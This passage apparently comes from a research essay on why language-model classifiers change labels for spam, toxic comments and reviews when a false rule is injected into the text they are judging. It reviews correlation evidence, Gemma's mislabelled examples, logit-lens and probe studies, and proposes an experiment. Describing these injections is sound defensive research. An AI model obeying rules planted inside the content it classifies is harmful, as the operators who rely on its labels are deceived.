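Liu and colleagues argue that the models didn't really understand the texts. On their account, a model can do well on an easy task by using shortcuts alone. If it does, an injected rule only replaces one shortcut with another, without overriding any understanding.

Their evidence is that classifiers with higher accuracy on unaltered text also tended to have a higher attack success rate (ASR), with a correlation of *r* = 0.616 (*p* = 0.014). We would expect the opposite if high accuracy came from careful reading and careful reading protected against false rules.

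The two figures fit a sample of 15 points, one for each of the five models on each of the three tasks:

*t* = *r*√(*n* − 2) / √(1 − *r*²) = 0.616 × √13 / √(1 − 0.616²) ≈ 2.82

With 13 degrees of freedom, that gives a *p* of about 0.014. The 95% interval for *r* runs from 0.15 to 0.86, so the true relationship could be anywhere from very weak to very strong.

Even this interval is too narrow, because the points aren't independent. Each task contributes five points and each model three. Suppose emails are easy to classify and, for unrelated reasons, easy to attack. All five email points would then raise the correlation, although they reflect a single fact about emails. If the whole pattern comes from differences between tasks, there are only three cases to compare, and three tasks would rank in the same order on accuracy and ASR one time in six by chance. Separate correlations within each task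 would avoid this problem, but each would rest on only five models.

Easy tasks may also differ in ways unrelated to shortcuts. For example, a more accurate classifier's attack success rate covers more borderline items, whose labels are probably the easiest to change.

General ability could be another common cause. Liu and colleagues found that a model's accuracy correlated less strongly with its success as the attacker (*r* = 0.416, *p* = 0.123) than with its vulnerability. They treat accuracy as a predictor of vulnerability but not of attacking skill, yet with 15 data points the two correlations aren't clearly different. Perhaps more capable models are better both at choosing criteria that an item fails and at applying whatever criteria they receive.

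A more direct test would compare reviews within one task. If the shortcut account is right, a false rule should change more labels among reviews that a simple word count also classifies correctly than among reviews that require closer reading.

### What Gemma wrote about the texts

The best evidence against the shortcut account comes from the same paper. In its published examples, Gemma-3-27B describes the text quite well but mislabels it. It calls the abusive comment rude and the hostile review "highly critical", yet labels the comment non-toxic and the review positive. It explains that the review should count as positive "based on the given rules". We would expect this from a model that understood the text but misjudged who may set the criteria.

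Gemma must have got the rudeness it describes from the comment, because the injected rule doesn't mention rudeness. This holds even though such explanations may not reflect what caused the label, a doubt strengthened here by the label coming before the reasons.

It is less certain how closely Gemma had to read the texts to describe them. The comment is little more than two swear words, so it could also be identified as offensive from a list of swear words. The review is better evidence, because Gemma distinguished complaints about the graphics from complaints about the story. But Gemma also wrote that the review was entirely about technical aspects, overlooking the reviewer's verdict that this was the worst B-movie they had ever seen.

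The researchers also chose the examples. For contrast, they show three cases in which Gemma refused an injected command. Those kinds of command nearly always worked on Gemma in the main results without a defence, so the refusals are either very unusual or come from prompts that included a defence. The examples show that Gemma sometimes describes a text correctly while mislabelling it, but they do not show how often. Someone could measure this by taking every negative review that Gemma called positive and counting how many of its explanations still describe the reviewer as unhappy with the film.

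### Reading, choosing criteria and checking

A correct label depends on at least three abilities. The model has to represent what the text means, know which criteria apply, and check claims about the text against the text itself. In symbols,

label = *k*(*c*, *m*(*x*))

where *m*(*x*) is what the model makes of the item *x*, *c* is the criterion it uses, and *k* is the check of one against the other. A fault in any of them can produce a wrong label.

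In the lottery example, reading the email means noticing that a stranger wants bank details. Choosing criteria means recognising that the sender can't decide what counts as spam. Checking claims means rejecting the false statement that the email makes no urgent request.

A model's accuracy on unaltered text is evidence that it reads the text, although shortcuts can also produce accurate answers. A bare rule mostly tests which criteria the model uses, because the rule makes no claim about the particular item. Random criteria came with fake reasoning that often described the item falsely, so they test whether the model checks claims against the text. Gemma accepted many of these false claims, so its errors can't all come from wrongly treating the injected rule as authoritative. Someone who wrongly accepted a rule that spam must contain an urgent request would still see the urgent request in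 the lottery email.

A recent benchmark tests the choice of criteria more directly. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, wrote 3,500 questions in seven subjects, including physics, history and statistics. Each prompt presents a false theory and several worked examples that follow it, then asks a question about the real world. The wording hints that the theory is, for instance, somebody's personal idea, but never calls it false. The researchers counted answers that matched reality (*N*ᵣ) and answers that matched the theory (*N*ₜ), and calculated

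Reality Rate = *N*ᵣ / (*N*ᵣ + *N*ₜ)

Among six recent models, Reality Rates ranged from 13.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 55.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Kimi K3 second at 44.8%. For a family of Qwen3 models, removing both the theory and the examples raised the rate by an average of 43.8 points. These models could often answer correctly but gave the other answer because of the prompt.

Some of these errors may be reasonable interpretations of an unclear request, since a series of worked examples is normally meant to be continued. The benchmark also contains no hostile text. But it does show that recent, capable models can apply a rule that contradicts a fact they have learned, which makes it more plausible that a classifier can understand a text and still follow an injected rule that gives it the wrong label.

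It also offers another explanation for the correlation between accuracy and ASR. Models that are good at applying criteria from their prompt may classify well when the criteria are right and badly when they are wrong. Between the smallest Qwen3 model and the 14-billion-parameter one, the score on a general test of learning from examples rose from 44.9% to 72.3%, while the Reality Rate fell slightly, from 27.6% to 24.1%.

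Li and colleagues then trained models on some prompts where the rule in the examples applied to the question and others where it didn't. Accuracy about the real world improved by 9.2% on average across four models, and the models also got better at learning from valid examples. If the original models had lacked the facts, practice in deciding when a rule applies shouldn't have helped much.

Knowing that a statement no longer applies may not stop it from influencing a model, either. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) tested short texts that give a day for a meeting and then correct it. In eight of nine models, the withdrawn day still influenced later predictions. Its odds against the correct day were 1.8 to 10 times higher than in a control. A model could therefore recognise that an injected rule is void and still give it some weight.

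### Why reviews are the best test of reading

Whether a comment is toxic or an email is spam depends on a policy, so a model that follows an injected labeling rule may have fully understood the text but applied the wrong policy.

A wrong label on a review is harder to excuse as a change of policy, because an operator's policy can't change whether a reviewer liked a film. The injected rule for reviews labels every review that fails its criteria "positive", even when the reviewer hated the film, which contradicts the ordinary meaning of the word. An operator might want to collect only complaints about the plot, but would then label the rest "other" rather than "positive".

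If models accepted false rules only because policies are flexible, the rules should have been much less effective on reviews than on comments or emails. The bare rule did change far fewer of Qwen3-4B's correct labels on reviews, but it worked best on reviews for Gemma.

Even this doesn't show that Gemma misread the reviews. It may have used "positive" to label every review the rule didn't cover, whatever the word usually means. That would be odd, since some models ignore even an operator's definition when it conflicts with the familiar meaning of a label. But we can't rule it out from the label alone, so we need to either ask a second question about the same review or look inside the model.

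### Answers inside the model

The rule came after the item, and the model's internal state at each token depends only on that token and earlier ones. The states for the words of a review are therefore the same with and without the rule. Whatever the model had computed by the end of the review is still available when it processes the rule, and the rule can change only the computation that follows the review.

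This argument has two limits. The model's hidden states for the review may contain only shallow cues, in which case there was little understanding to preserve. The model may also partly sum up the review at later tokens, where the rule can interfere.

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) looked for correct answers that a model computes and then loses. They tested 11 models on 14 classification datasets, including sentiment and hate speech. The prompts contained up to 40 labelled examples. The labels in a prompt were either all correct or all wrong, and when they were wrong, every text of one class got the same wrong label.

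A language model passes its internal state through a stack of layers and converts the state after the last layer into a score for each possible next token. Halawi and colleagues applied the same conversion after every layer ℓ, a method called the *logit lens*:

scores after layer ℓ = *W* · LayerNorm(*h*ℓ)

Here *h*ℓ is the state at the last token of the prompt, LayerNorm rescales it, and *W* is the matrix the model uses to produce its scores. The result is roughly the answer the model would give if it stopped at layer ℓ.

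In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with true and false examples, but it diverged sharply in later layers. In GPT-J, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. When the researchers switched off GPT-J's layers after the sixteenth, its average accuracy rose from 37.4% to 47.7% with false examples and fell only from 65.5% to 64.0% with true ones. They traced part of the effect to attention heads that copy the labels of similar earlier examples. Removing five such heads reduced the accuracy gap between true and false examples by 38.9% on average.

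This is good evidence that GPT-J's later layers made its answers worse, but the answers from earlier layers weren't especially good. Guessing would score about 37%, going by the usual number of labels in each dataset, so the shortened model was about 11 points better than chance and still well below the 64.0% it reached with true examples. Shortening the other models in the same way gained less than three points for GPT2-XL and less than one for GPT-NeoX, where the standard errors were about 1.5 points.

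The mechanism can't be quite the same for an injected rule, because the heads copy labels from similar examples and a bare rule comes with none. Halawi and colleagues found a similar pattern with injected prompts in a preliminary check, but nobody seems to have applied the logit lens to false classification rules.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found wider gaps between what models represent and what they answer. The study compared six base models, which only continue text, with versions that had gone through post-training, which turns them into assistants. The models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes on their internal states separated the two kinds of text well, but their answers separated them poorly and often ranked them in the wrong order. A preference for one answer can't by itself explain the wrong order.

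Laubrock also tested whether models can tell if a statement is true, including statements with a negation. Probes recovered the truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models didn't use this information in their answers. Post-training corrected those answers, but it made answers about authorship worse on average. So a model can represent the correct answer and still give a wrong one, and post-training can make it better or worse at using what it represents.

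We can't assume, though, that a model has the correct answer internally whenever it gives a wrong one. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026), a study of how models settle on an answer, notes that the gap between internal states and output is near zero on standard tests of knowledge. Sentiment classification may be different, because the evidence is in the prompt and the model doesn't have to recall it.

Probes also have weaknesses. Halawi and colleagues point out that a probe can find information that the model never uses, which is why they preferred the logit lens. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that a model can represent the same content as factual early in a conversation and as non-factual later. A probe trained on plain reviews might therefore give misleading results once the prompt contains a rule.

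*Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) notes that a model may still follow injected text even when its internal states contain a trace of that text. A similar gap between internal states and behavior may exist when a model chooses which criteria to apply.

### Can a few variables replace a classifier?

If classifiers rely on shortcuts, simple rules should reproduce their decisions. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this on small Qwen3.5 models they had trained separately for each task. Their program converts the model's intermediate states into words. A variable such as "bad" turns on if that word ranks high at any point in the text, even if the text doesn't contain it. The program then selects the variables that best distinguish the classifier's two answers and adds them up with fixed weights.

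Rules built from a single internal variable reproduced an average of 76.7% of the classifier's decisions across six tasks with two labels, and rules built from 16 variables reproduced 88.8%. The table compares the 16-variable rules with rules built from 16 words that appear in the text. The last column is for a rule that always gives the classifier's more common answer. All figures are the percentage of the classifier's decisions that each rule reproduced.

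| Task | Internal variables | Literal words | Most common answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spam text messages | 98.3 | 92.3 | 50.0 |
| IMDb reviews | 89.5 | 69.8 | 52.2 |
| Toxic comments | 90.5 | 61.0 | 57.2 |

The short rules don't prove that the classifiers are shallow. A single variable, whether the reviewer liked the film, could also reproduce the decisions of someone who understood every review perfectly. Whether a classifier is shallow depends on how much work goes into computing the variable.

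The column for literal words shows that sixteen words are nearly enough to reproduce the spam classifier, so the shortcut account is quite plausible for spam. Literal words do much worse on reviews, and on toxic comments they do barely better than always giving the most common answer. Across the six tasks, when a variable was on, its own name appeared in the text only about 10% of the time. These classifiers were evidently doing more than spotting a few words, although their internal variables could still reflect loose associations rather than meaning.

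The rules were also worse at reproducing the classifiers' mistakes, where shortcuts should be most visible. On 281 items that the classifiers got wrong, the 16-variable rules gave the same answer 66.2% of the time. Gao and colleagues didn't inject any false rules, and a model trained for one task may work differently from a general model that receives the task in a prompt. A model trained only to recognise spam may not be able to apply a new rule.

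### Misleading instructions, and what people do with them

Researchers once took a model's failure to follow its prompt as a sign of poor understanding. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, gave models more than 30 prompts for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Some prompts described the task, while others contained an irrelevant remark or asked a different question, such as whether the text was about sport. Most models learned the task from a few examples just as fast with an irrelevant prompt as with a proper one. Without any examples, one model scored 78% both with a proper question and with a question about grammar. If it had been judging the grammar, it would have scored 52.7%.

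Webson and Pavlick inferred that the models probably didn't understand instructions the way people do. They also warned that accuracy can't measure understanding directly, because a person might understand an instruction but lack the skill to carry it out or choose not to. A false rule creates the reverse problem, since a model may follow a criterion it should ignore.

In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) later gave similar prompts to people. They collected 597 responses from online workers in the United States and excluded 93 participants who had answered too quickly. They chose sentences for which the misleading question and the original task had opposite answers. People usually answered the misleading question, whereas most of the models still did the original task. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 behaved more like people, though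 its results varied a lot between prompts. When the prompt contained only an irrelevant remark, people ignored it and did the original task about as well as the models.

So following a strange instruction can be normal human behaviour, and ignoring one isn't necessarily a failure of understanding. But the instructions in this study came from the experimenters, whom the participants had good reason to obey, so the study isn't evidence of how people treat a rule in the text they are judging.

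Nobody seems to have tested human moderators with the false rules from the Singapore experiment. A moderator who found a definition of toxicity at the end of a comment would probably treat it as an odd part of the comment, since the website would display both in the same box. If the same definition came from their manager, most moderators would presumably apply it, and nobody would conclude that they can't recognise an insult. Some would also fall for a forged message from the manager. They would be mistaken about the source of the rule but could still understand the comment perfectly.

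This comparison only partly fits Gemma. A moderator who believed a forged rule would probably still object if the message also misdescribed the comment, for instance by denying that it contained an obvious threat. Gemma often accepted such descriptions. A fair comparison would also have to give people the instruction, the comment and the rule as one block of plain text, as the model receives them, without the website's layout. People might then make more mistakes about who wrote what.

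### An experiment to separate the two explanations

The experiment should use film reviews with hidden star ratings, because the rating records what the reviewer thought. The reviews should be newer than the model's training data, so the model can't have memorised them. Laubrock used unpublished student messages for the same reason.

A model that only counts harsh words would often guess an ordinary review's rating correctly, so the researchers would need pairs of reviews that share nearly all their words but reach opposite verdicts. For example, a reviewer might list the same faults in both versions, but dismiss them at the end of one and call them unforgivable at the end of the other. Human readers would have to confirm each review's verdict and estimate its star rating.

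One test would have the model label a review as positive or negative in some runs and estimate how many stars out of ten the reviewer gave in others. The false rule mentions only the label, so a model that understood the review has no reason to change its star estimate. The rule should come without fake reasoning, which would make it hard to separate the model's choice of criteria from whether it checks the reasoning. Using an irrelevant rule of the same length would show how much any added text changes the estimates.

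Let *F* be the average estimate for the favourable reviews and *U* the average for the unfavourable ones, counting only pairs in which the false rule changed both labels. With subscript 0 for the runs without the rule and 1 for the runs with it, the share of the difference that survives is

*R* = (*F*₁ − *U*₁) / (*F*₀ − *U*₀)

Suppose the average estimates are 8 and 3 stars without the rule, and 7.5 and 3.5 with it. Then *R* is 4/5, or 0.8, so the model still distinguishes the reviews well even though it mislabels all of them. If the estimates had reversed as the labels did, *R* would be negative.

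| Result on the paired reviews | Best explanation |
| --- | --- |
| The estimates hardly differ, even without the rule | The model relied on word cues and did not understand the verdicts |
| The estimates differ, and *R* is close to 1 | The model understood the reviews but accepted the wrong criterion |
| The estimates differ without the rule, but *R* is near or below 0 | The model could understand the reviews, but the rule disrupted its use of that understanding |

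With an open model, the researchers could also apply the logit lens to the runs that ask for a label. If the model understood the review and applied the wrong criterion late in its processing, the correct label should be the most probable label in the middle layers but not in the later ones. If the correct label is never the most probable, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may represent the verdict in a form that the logit lens can't detect.

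A follow-up could test whether a model checks claims against the review by adding a false one, such as that the review doesn't criticise the plot, and then asking directly whether the review criticises the plot. A model could fail this test even if its star estimates stayed the same.

For recent models and clearly written reviews, *R* seems most likely to be close to 1, because Gemma's descriptions of the texts were mostly right even when its labels were wrong. But Gemma also accepted false reports, which is a reason to expect a lower *R*, at least once the fake reasoning is added back.
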